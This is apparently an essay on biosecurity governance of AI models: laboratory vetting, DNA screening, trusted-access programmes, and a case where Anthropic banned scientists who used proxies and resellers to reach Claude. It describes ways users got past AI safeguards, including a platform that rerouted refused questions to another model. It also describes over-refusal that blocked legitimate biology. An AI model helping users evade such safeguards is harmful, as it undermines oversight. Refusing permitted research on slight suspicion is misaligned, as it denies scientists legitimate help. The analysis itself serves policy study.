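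The Commission's powers are better suited to judging whether a company manages its risks adequately than whether a particular virologist should get an answer. A company can also change its filter in a day without training a new model, so there would be no new count of computing operations to alert the Commission. The Commission would have to learn of the change from the company's reports, from its own tests or from outsiders who noticed that the model was answering different questions.

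## Vetting the user: registered laboratories and trusted access

The text of a request reveals little about intent, so a reviewer can instead judge the person and the institution making it. The reviewer decides in advance whom to trust, then gives those people materials or answers that a stranger would not get. The United States does this with laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, and companies that sell synthetic DNA do it with their customers. AI companies have recently set up similar programmes for biologists.

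### The Select Agent Program

In 1995 an American microbiologist with ties to a white-supremacist group claimed to represent a laboratory and obtained plague bacteria by post from a reputable supplier. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime in itself, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress ordered controls on transfers of such pathogens in 1996 and extended them to possession after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

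The CDC and the Department of Agriculture now run these controls together as the Federal Select Agent Program. It covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. A laboratory that wants to keep one of them has four main duties:

1. It registers with the government, lists the agents, rooms and people involved, and names an official who is responsible for compliance. A registration lasts up to three years.
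2. Everyone who will have access gives fingerprints to the FBI for a security risk assessment. The FBI looks for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, or citizenship of a country that the United States designates as a sponsor of terrorism.
3. The laboratory keeps an inventory of stored agents and a record of who used them. It must report any theft, loss or release immediately.
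4. Federal inspectors visit, sometimes without warning.

For the most dangerous agents, the employer must also judge whether each person is reliable enough to have access, and keep watching for changes in their behaviour. Unlike the funding policies on dual-use research, these rules carry criminal penalties and apply to private laboratories too.

### What the checks achieved and missed

Some evidence suggests that registered laboratories keep control of their pathogens. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss, and Release Reports in the United States*, reviewed 727 reports from 2004 to 2010. They found one confirmed loss, of a shipment in transit, and no confirmed theft. But very few people try to steal a pathogen, so the record might have looked similar with weaker checks. Inventories are also less reliable for bacteria, which can multiply, so a full set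 of vials does not prove that nobody has taken any.

The worst known biological attack in the United States probably came from inside a trusted laboratory. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in his charge, but that it was "not possible to reach a definitive conclusion" about their origin from that evidence alone. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case.

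The FBI began checking laboratory workers only in 2003, after the anthrax letters, so the letters don't show whether the checks work. But Ivins continued to work with anthrax until late 2007. If the FBI was right that he sent the letters, its own checks had let the attacker keep his access. Checks for convictions and other formal bars can't identify a dangerous person who has none, so the later requirement for employers to monitor behaviour was a sensible addition.

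Vetting also does little to prevent honest mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that a laboratory in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax samples that it believed were dead. The samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories.

Scientists feared that the rules would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using a common bacterium outside the rules for comparison. The number of papers and authors grew, and more organisations worked together. American researchers wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on the kinds of anthrax research that didn't need live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left the field faster than those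 who studied the comparison bacterium.

The largest loss was in efficiency. Researchers published between a half and a fifth as many papers per million dollars of federal research money as before. The rules may not explain all of that drop, because biodefence budgets rose sharply after 2001 and fast-growing fields often spend money less efficiently. The growth in funding could also have hidden some of the damage to output. The number of registered sites has since fallen from about 290 in 2015 to about 230 in the early 2020s, but that count includes no breakdown of which laboratories gave up, merged or no longer needed the agents.

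### Checking who buys synthetic DNA

A scientist can now order a stretch of DNA instead of growing the organism it came from. Many suppliers therefore compare each order with known dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible use for the DNA. Either check alone would be weak, because a legitimate virologist may need a worrying sequence and someone using a false identity may order a harmless one.

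On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on DNA screening, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

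The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Like the rules on gain-of-function research, it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It would not have applied to the privately funded team that synthesised horsepox. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut suppliers that do. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier, and reports that major American synthesis companies support market-wide legislation.

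### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI offers biologists several kinds of trusted access. The main three differ in who may apply and which model they get.

| Programme | Who may apply | What OpenAI considers | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security and the intended use | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
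| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology research purpose | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and fit with the institution's mission | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biological work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations, worldwide since September 2026 | Public benefit, governance and security | A specialised model for life-science research |

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Approved institutions get fuller answers, but the models still block anything associated with weapons or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. Institutions apply through their account representative, so a laboratory that isn't already a customer has no obvious way to apply.

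OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme has a public application form and does not require an existing contract. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists permitted work ranging from vaccine development and public health to supervised teaching. On the form, the organisation is asked to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. Giving false information is a breach of contract. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund, and the customer must cover certain costs if someone breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim.

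OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a preview for qualified business customers in the United States. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that participating organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure settings. On 11 September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October.

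Governments and developers of defences against outbreaks have separate access routes. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that trusted defenders should have strong tools before less responsible people can use similar ones. Approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research as the US government defines it. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to write its own definition, but its customers have to deal with the government definition's unclear boundary between banned research and research that only needs review.

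### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable and to vetted users as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards for their field. Biologists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the programme had just enrolled its first participants and that access to Mythos was limited to organisations in the United States. Life scientists can now apply for the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

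Google DeepMind has published much less about its selection process. Its *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) says the company gives "trusted researchers" its latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures, and counts more than 15 partnerships over the previous year, but doesn't explain how a researcher becomes trusted. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google is extending this access to governments and biosecurity organisations. Choosing partners privately may work for a few dozen projects, but an outsider can't tell whether Google has rejected a laboratory or never considered it.

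### Four premises

The argument for credentialed access is that credentials are a reliable sign of intent, institutions supervise their members, users don't share accounts, and the people left out lose little. If all four were true, vetting would stop dangerous users while hardly hindering science.

Credentials are weak evidence of good intent. A doctorate and a university post take years to obtain, which deters casual troublemakers, and the people who hold them have careers to lose. But credentials are much stronger evidence of ability, which makes a malicious person more dangerous. Vetting can still reduce the total risk by keeping the number of people with access small.

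Righetti's model of bioterrorism gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Multiplying his central inputs estimates how often someone able to make an influenza-like virus would attempt an attack. The totals are higher than those from his full simulations, so the comparison between rows is more useful than any single figure.

| Who gets help from AI | Attempts by capable people per 1,000 years |
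|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 |
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 12 |
| Those biologists and all science and engineering graduates | 138 |
| Everyone | 176 |

In this calculation, a laboratory biologist with AI is nearly four times as likely as another science graduate to be a capable attacker. But limiting access to the 150,000 biologists avoids about 98% of the attempts that AI would add, because the other groups are much larger. Giving access to everyone with a science degree would lose most of that benefit. The calculation assumes that nobody outside the approved group can get the same help from a different model, which is increasingly unrealistic.

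Institutional supervision has a mixed record. Texas A&M was a registered laboratory, yet it reported an infection more than a year late. OpenAI relies more on the institution's word than the Select Agent Program does, because its terms let it demand documents but don't mention inspections. A university that promptly reports misuse may also lose its access, which discourages reporting. The Select Agent Program creates the same incentive, but its inspectors can find what a laboratory hasn't reported.

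Accounts are quite easy to share. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one platform that forwarded requests from many life scientists. The FBI assesses each person who will handle a select agent, whereas OpenAI's terms make the organisation with access responsible for controlling who uses it. Even nationality, which a passport would establish, can be hard to check online. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

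How much excluded users lose depends on what they study. A doctor or student may hardly notice the restrictions. After Anthropic's August update, Fable 5 diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. But it still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, had already complained that the restrictions would hold back work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

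Drug designers could lose a lot if they are refused access. About half of the protein binders that Mythos 5.1 designed worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10–15% that is typical for the field. Binders are molecules that attach to a target in the body, and designing one is an early step towards many drugs. On a later test of the same skill, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5, which is easier to obtain, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A rejected scientist may therefore be held back more by a filter that blocks answers than by having a weaker model.

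### Three applicants

A retired virologist who analyses public genome data at home may be as competent and well-meaning as any professor, but has no institution to vouch for the work and so cannot get access through OpenAI's biology form. Anthropic is a little more flexible. *Expanding support for scientists* offers free subscriptions only to the heads of academic and non-profit laboratories, but lets any researcher apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Those credits pay for use of the models but do not give access to restricted biology.

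Rejecting this applicant provides little security if a capable open-weight model will answer the same questions without monitoring. A university or scientific society could instead sponsor the virologist for one project. The company could then unlock only the relevant subject, much as BioTIER's middle tier reserves some answers for verified researchers, and review the conversations more closely than usual. For specialised biological tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) similarly recommends stricter checks on users as a tool's risk rises, and argues that offering tools through a supervised online service can widen access.

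Suppose a public-health laboratory with four scientists in a poor country wants help interpreting samples from an outbreak. Its purpose is plainly legitimate, and wrongly refusing it could lead to deaths far beyond its city. Until September, it could not have used GPT-Rosalind because OpenAI limited the model to American customers. It may now be eligible, but it would struggle to divide sensitive duties among so few staff or appoint someone to watch for insider threats. It might also have no lawyer to assess the clause on third-party claims, though OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally accept it.

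Written policies are a poor measure of a laboratory's trustworthiness because they partly reflect the size of its administration. A regional health agency could vouch for laboratories that lack supervision, and could supervise several of them at once. Companies could also approve these laboratories before an outbreak, since it is hard to start checking references during an emergency. During the bird flu dispute, officials failed to find a way to share restricted details with the countries that most needed them.

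The credentialed insider is the hardest case because this person passes every check. The institution is real, the biography is accurate, and the stated project may be under way. The only safeguards left are those that still apply after approval, such as blocking weapons-related answers and monitoring what approved users ask. AI companies can monitor insiders more closely than laboratories can, because they can compare every question with the approved project, while a laboratory's inventory records only which vials are in a freezer.

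Customers' demands for privacy may weaken this advantage. Under a system that Anthropic plans to offer businesses, the customer stores the conversations, automated filters check them, and the customer does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets but leaves employers to identify their own insiders. For the most sensitive biology, a reviewer from outside the organisation should see at least the serious alerts.

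### Who profits from the gate?

An AI company that vets biologists also sells to them, and it may have scientific ambitions of its own. In June 2026 Anthropic began a programme to develop drugs for diseases that the pharmaceutical industry neglects, and by September it had opened a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). Anthropic could in principle use its best model while keeping a rival waiting for approval. OpenAI reserves the right to restrict access "in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, which is a broader purpose than preventing misuse.

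The companies can reasonably reply that a company that cared only about money would approve more biologists, because each one it turns away is a lost customer. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life-science products, told Axios in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* that the aim was to maximise use while reducing the potential for misuse. Anthropic says that it is not competing with drug and biotechnology companies, and Deutscher suggests that it may license its discoveries to them. Anthropic also doesn't appear to charge extra for trusted access. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, less than the $10 and $50 that Anthropic charged for the public Fable 5.1.

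This is a better answer to the charge that companies create scarcity to raise prices than to the charge that they favour the wrong applicants. A large drug company brings in more revenue than a small public laboratory and is easier to check, so an AI company could neglect the laboratory without any ill will. Publishing application numbers, approval numbers and waiting times by country and type of institution would show whether this was happening. Rejected applicants should also be able to appeal to someone outside the sales team.

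DNA suppliers have the same conflict of interest, and the new federal policy offers a partial remedy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set standards for verifying customers and test suppliers' defences instead of accepting their assurances. A similar body could send AI companies applications from fake customers and real small laboratories, and count how many of each they approved.

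## A hard case: Anthropic blocks working scientists

Some scientists who can't get approved access to an AI model use it anyway. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of Claude, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Five of its cases concerned biology, including the chikungunya and orthopoxvirus grant applications. The users appeared to be working scientists, and all had bypassed Anthropic's ban on using Claude in their region.

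### What the five users wanted

In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with the chikungunya application. The applicants wanted to find changes that would help the virus spread and escape the immune system. Their results might have helped someone develop a treatment, which chikungunya still lacks. But Anthropic saw that a military institute would host the work and opened an investigation, even though the filter had blocked every exchange about the application. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' locations, and told government authorities and the affected AI companies. After the platform's operator returned, Claude helped edit research papers from the same project, so the scientists had evidently gone beyond a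 proposal.

A second user studied how bird flu adapts to mammals and why it sometimes causes severe disease outside the lungs. The research could help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, disguising their location and using an anonymous email address. Labels in the data suggested that the research group already had samples of the virus. Because of the filters on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used only two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mostly clerical help with a project in its early stages.

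The orthopoxvirus application came from a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. It aimed to explain how these viruses disable an immune defence, and the filter let it through. Anthropic was suspicious largely because of the account, which a reseller had opened under a random email address shortly before using it.

The other two cases concerned toxins. One researcher catalogued animal venoms and designed new molecules from them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules could also have been paralysing agents. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme, mostly for medical purposes, and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filter hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these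 were experts working on new compounds.

The filter fully stopped only the original chikungunya request, although news coverage described blocked attempts. In the other four cases, Anthropic banned the accounts after Claude had helped.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company did not say how many had that potential. We can't infer the number from the five published cases, because Anthropic chose them for being especially notable. If the number were ten, a company that treated every biologist at those institutions as dangerous would be wrong about at least 25 projects, and perhaps about most of the other ten.

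### What Anthropic could not determine

Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate or malicious and chose caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

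A simple calculation shows how far this argument for caution can go. Suppose that helping a malicious project does 1,000 times as much damage as refusing a legitimate one. If *p* is the chance that a request is malicious, refusing does less damage on average when:

1,000 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > about 0.1%

By this reasoning, Anthropic could be almost certain that a scientist was innocent and still be right to refuse. But the same reasoning could justify refusing to help with much of ordinary virology, and the ratio of 1,000 is a guess. Refusing also does harm. Sørensen (2026) writes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Anthropic's limits on biology have frustrated many people doing legitimate research, including hobbyists.

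### Koblentz's objections

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the published cases whether the research was connected to a biological weapons programme.

He pointed out that the pathogens already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is "not suspicious on its own". This is a good answer to suspicion based on the choice of virus, but it is weaker in the chikungunya case, where Anthropic was also worried about what the applicants wanted to do to the virus. Scientists have a good reason to study chikungunya because it is common, but Anthropic notes that this would also make a deliberate release hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

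Koblentz also thinks a military connection proves little, because armed forces have to protect their troops from disease. The United States military pays for research on many infections for this reason. A military sponsor may be a good reason to look more closely, as Anthropic did, but an investigator who relied on that alone would also suspect a lot of research meant to protect troops.

His third objection is that the scientists may have hidden simply to get the best tools for their careers, though secrecy can also be a sign of a weapons programme. Another specialist in AI and biosecurity, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European colleagues already get. This explanation seems right for the disguised locations. A scientist in an excluded country has to break Anthropic's rule to use Claude for anything,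 so breaking it reveals little about the research. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain this way, though a scientist might have made it to protect a trade secret or comply with a national secrecy rule.

Two former US officials who read the report before publication were much more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples" of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the CDC, called them real-world support for the fear that bad actors were secretly using AI to make pathogens. Both went further than Anthropic, which did not claim that the scientists intended harm. The public evidence better supports Koblentz's caution, but Anthropic withheld names and technical details, so outsiders can't check whether the full evidence would support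 the officials' reading.

### Inglesby's objection

Inglesby, who had opposed funding the riskiest flu experiments, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and publishing them. "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary," he wrote in a comment that Gounder quotes. He considered it more serious that no US policy requires anyone to assess powerful AI models for biological risks to national security.

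He also told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know that the most powerful American models are undergoing such reviews. AI companies currently consult federal officials voluntarily. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, likewise saw having to rely on Anthropic as a reason for urgent regulation, according to Common Dreams.

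A legal duty would make it harder for a company to drop its safeguards when money was short, and it would also apply to competitors that never had any. But it would not address Koblentz's concern, because testing whether a model can help with dangerous virology does not show a government whether a particular virologist works for a weapons programme.

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that filters alone can't separate beneficial from harmful research, which is its main argument for vetting users. Later that September it enrolled the first biologists in its verification programme, and in the autumn it relaxed the filter on Claude Opus 5.5. These changes help legitimate scientists whom Anthropic is willing to serve, but an honest virologist in an excluded country still has no permitted way to get the same help.

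### What each reviewer can see

Koblentz said that judging such a case would require information about the researcher's publication record and interests, the institution's affiliations, and the funding, as well as evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A university's institutional review entity (IRE) would have some of this from the start, but Anthropic's misuse team had different evidence.

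| Evidence | Misuse team | IRE or federal board |
|---|---|---|
| Publication record | Available only if the user's real name is known | Available for the named investigator |
| Funding | Whatever the user mentions | Listed in the proposal |
| Facilities | Claims in a draft | The IRE can ask to see the laboratory; the board has a written risk assessment |
| Interview | Possible, but it may warn someone who is hiding | Easy to arrange |
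| Working conversations | Sometimes weeks of questions, drafts and corrections | Normally only the finished documents |
| Concealment | False locations, shared accounts, requests to be vague | Seldom visible |
| Related work | Other users of the same platform | Other projects at the same institution |

The misuse team's great advantage is its access to the working conversations. A university committee reads the version of a project that an investigator chooses to submit, while a misuse team may see what the investigator asked for first and what they later removed. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic saw an application that sought to strengthen the virus and, some weeks later, papers that emphasised its loss of function. The scientists may have been disguising the project, or they may have changed their plans, as the researchers behind one of the P3CO proposals did when they adopted a safer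 method. An IRE could ask them and look at their laboratory records, but the misuse team could only compare the texts.

The team also works with incomplete information. Some of the platform's users reached Claude through services that keep no record of conversations. When Anthropic could read the conversations, it could not be sure that the person typing would be the one doing the experiment.

Honest users could fairly easily supply the missing evidence. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists around the world. To check that applicants are scientists, the company would need to learn who they are and where they work. If a scientist agreed in advance, the misuse team could use the same information when a filter flags them. A secret weapons programme could also supply genuine publications and a real laboratory,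 so this evidence would help more with clearing scientists flagged by mistake than with catching attackers.

### The chikungunya application under each mechanism

Suppose civilian scientists at an American university had submitted the same application for federal money. The table gives the likely result under each of the main mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DURC policy, 2012 | No special review | Chikungunya was not among the fifteen listed agents |
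| P3CO, 2017 | Hard to predict | The funder would first have had to decide whether a mosquito-borne virus that rarely kills could cause a pandemic |
| Risk-benefit assessment | Ask for a safer design | A treatment would be valuable, but work on a weakened strain might answer some of the same questions |
| Institutional biosafety committee | Approve with conditions | Members would concentrate on protecting staff and preventing a release |
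| IRE | Recommend changes or refer it upwards | The applicants sought at least two of the listed outcomes |
| ITPRB, under the July 2026 policy | Find that it is probably DGOF, so no federal money | The aim is explicit, leaving only the question of how serious the consequences could be |
| Select Agent Program | No registration or FBI check | Chikungunya is not a select agent |
| Journal | Publish the results, perhaps with changes | Editors very rarely refuse finished work on security grounds |
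| AI company's filter | Block | The text describes strengthening a human virus |
| Trusted access | Block, even for an approved laboratory | OpenAI's biodefence programme, for example, excludes DGOF research |

Reviewers who consider what an experiment is meant to achieve would probably stop this one, but those who check a list of agents or the safety of the laboratory would let it through. If the applicants instead proposed only to remove functions from the virus, the federal board might well allow it.

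Anthropic therefore had a good reason to refuse that did not depend on any theory about weapons. Its filter blocked the request about two months before the US government announced its ban, but American reviewers would soon refuse to fund this kind of experiment no matter who proposed it. The military connection matters more to what Anthropic did next, because banning people and reporting them to a government requires judging the people as well as the experiment.

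None of these American reviewers had power over the real applicants, who worked abroad. Reviewers in the applicants' own country may have approved the project. Anthropic could refuse to help, but it couldn't make the scientists choose a safer design, which is often the most useful thing a local committee does.

### When a refused user goes elsewhere

The platform's academic customers disliked refusals, so its developer had a commercial reason to pass refused questions to a competitor's model. Anthropic found that Claude had written much of the software that rerouted the questions, which the developer had described as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether it answered.

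Refusal can still be worthwhile if the other models available are less capable. Suppose Claude would save a research team ten weeks and the next-best model would save it eight. Anthropic's refusal would then deprive the team of only two weeks' help. The bird flu researcher switched to a weaker Anthropic model, so the company limited the help it gave and could still see the work.

The opinion piece *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that, because Chinese models exist, restrictions would delay access to the newest capabilities by less than a year. Even if that is correct, that much time could be valuable to people developing a vaccine or better DNA screening, though it would matter much less to a state laboratory whose research takes many years.

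Displacement also changes the earlier calculation about caution. If everyone could replace Claude equally well, both the benefit and the cost of refusing would shrink, and the threshold would stay at 0.1%. But an organised platform can switch models automatically, while a lone scientist may simply give up. Suppose refusal removes 1% of the help that malicious users would get and half of the help that legitimate users would get:

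1,000 × 0.01 × *p* > 0.5 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > about 5%

The threshold is now nearly 50 times higher, so a company that wants to keep refusing requests on slight suspicion needs other companies to act on the same risk.

Companies already cooperate on the science. Experts from competing firms contributed to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which warns that combining AI agents with specialised biological tools may create abilities that testing each one separately would miss. A project divided between two companies' models raises a similar problem, because each company may see only a part that looks harmless. But warning another company about a user would often mean naming a customer, which pooling expertise doesn't require.

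A shared warning could also spread one company's mistake to others. When a journal rejects a paper, the author can send it to another editor who has no reason to know about the rejection. But if several AI companies exclude a scientist because of a single report, the scientist gets no independent second opinion. Each company that receives a warning should investigate before it bans anyone, and each warning should expire unless someone renews it with new evidence.

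The warning could often leave out the scientist. Anthropic did something similar with the fake dating apps. It gave other AI companies the details about their own models, and gave Apple and Google the details about their app stores. In the chikungunya case, a company could have warned competitors about the platform and its operator without naming the virologists who used it.

Even a good warning system would not cover every model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a banned user, and some developers may not cooperate. A product's name can also mislead users about which model is answering. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while presenting the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. A scientist who left Claude for Kimi after a refusal could have been using Claude again without knowing it, and Anthropic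 would have seen only one of Moonshot's accounts.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic does not say in its report whether it gave the banned scientists reasons, whether any of them appealed, or how it would correct a mistake. An IRE's review is far from perfect, but the investigator knows it is happening and helps prepare the documents.

All five cases involved regions that Anthropic excludes, so it could ban the users without proving anything about biology. The bans are defensible because the users had broken the regional rule, but they leave the more serious suspicion untested. A scientist could lose an appeal for disguising their location and never get to answer the suspicion of helping a weapons programme. Other companies and a government may already have heard about that suspicion.

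Notice can help people evade enforcement. Someone who learns exactly which sentence set off a filter can rewrite it, and an operator who learns which accounts the team has found can protect the rest. The company could avoid most of this risk by naming the rule and the general subject, such as "enhancing a human virus", without explaining how it detected the problem. In urgent cases it could suspend the account first and give its reasons afterwards.

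The appeal should go to someone who took no part in the original decision and knows the relevant biology. The scientist could supply the evidence Koblentz asks for, including publications, funding and institutional approvals. If the appeal succeeds, the company should restore the account, correct its records and tell everyone who received a warning. Otherwise the mistake could follow the scientist to another company.

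Shared accounts, like the one behind the orthopoxvirus application, need particular care. In a case that did not involve biology, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group developing military drones in Russia but found that eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Closing a whole network may be the only way to stop its operator, but it doesn't show that everyone who used the network did something wrong.

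### Telling a university or a government

Unlike an AI company, a university can visit the laboratory, check whether a committee has approved the project and interview the scientist. Telling the university makes sense if someone appears to be working outside an approved plan and the team is confident of that person's identity. It makes little sense if the institution itself is the suspected sponsor, as the military institute was, because the warning would go to the people running the project.

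The consequences for a scientist could be serious even at a well-run university, because an American university must report potential DGOF research to its main federal funder. The company should first ask whether the work has approval, and should not present its suspicion as a finding.

Reporting a scientist to a government requires stronger evidence. Anthropic argues that learning about dual-use research early allows time for advocacy, policy action and, "in the most extreme cases", law enforcement. It told authorities about the chikungunya case but did not say whether it gave them the scientists' names. A government can often plan its defences with only a description of the research, so a company should usually withhold names until it has evidence of intent to harm, illegal possession of a pathogen or an immediate danger.

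Virologists have reason to worry about how a government would use a report from an AI company. KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* describes charges against a scientist at a federal laboratory in Montana, the FBI's detention of a former government health aide, and a funding ban on a virus researcher in North Carolina. In each case, senior officials and members of Congress had relied on unproven theories that reckless experiments had harmed the public. Some of those accused may have broken rules. But when officials rely on such theories, even a tentative report could do lasting damage to an innocent person.

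If the company reports a scientist, it should separate what it observed from what it inferred, and include the innocent explanations. It should tell the scientist about the report after a fixed period unless the authorities show that doing so would endanger an investigation. If an investigation clears the scientist, the company should send a correction to every organisation that received the original warning.
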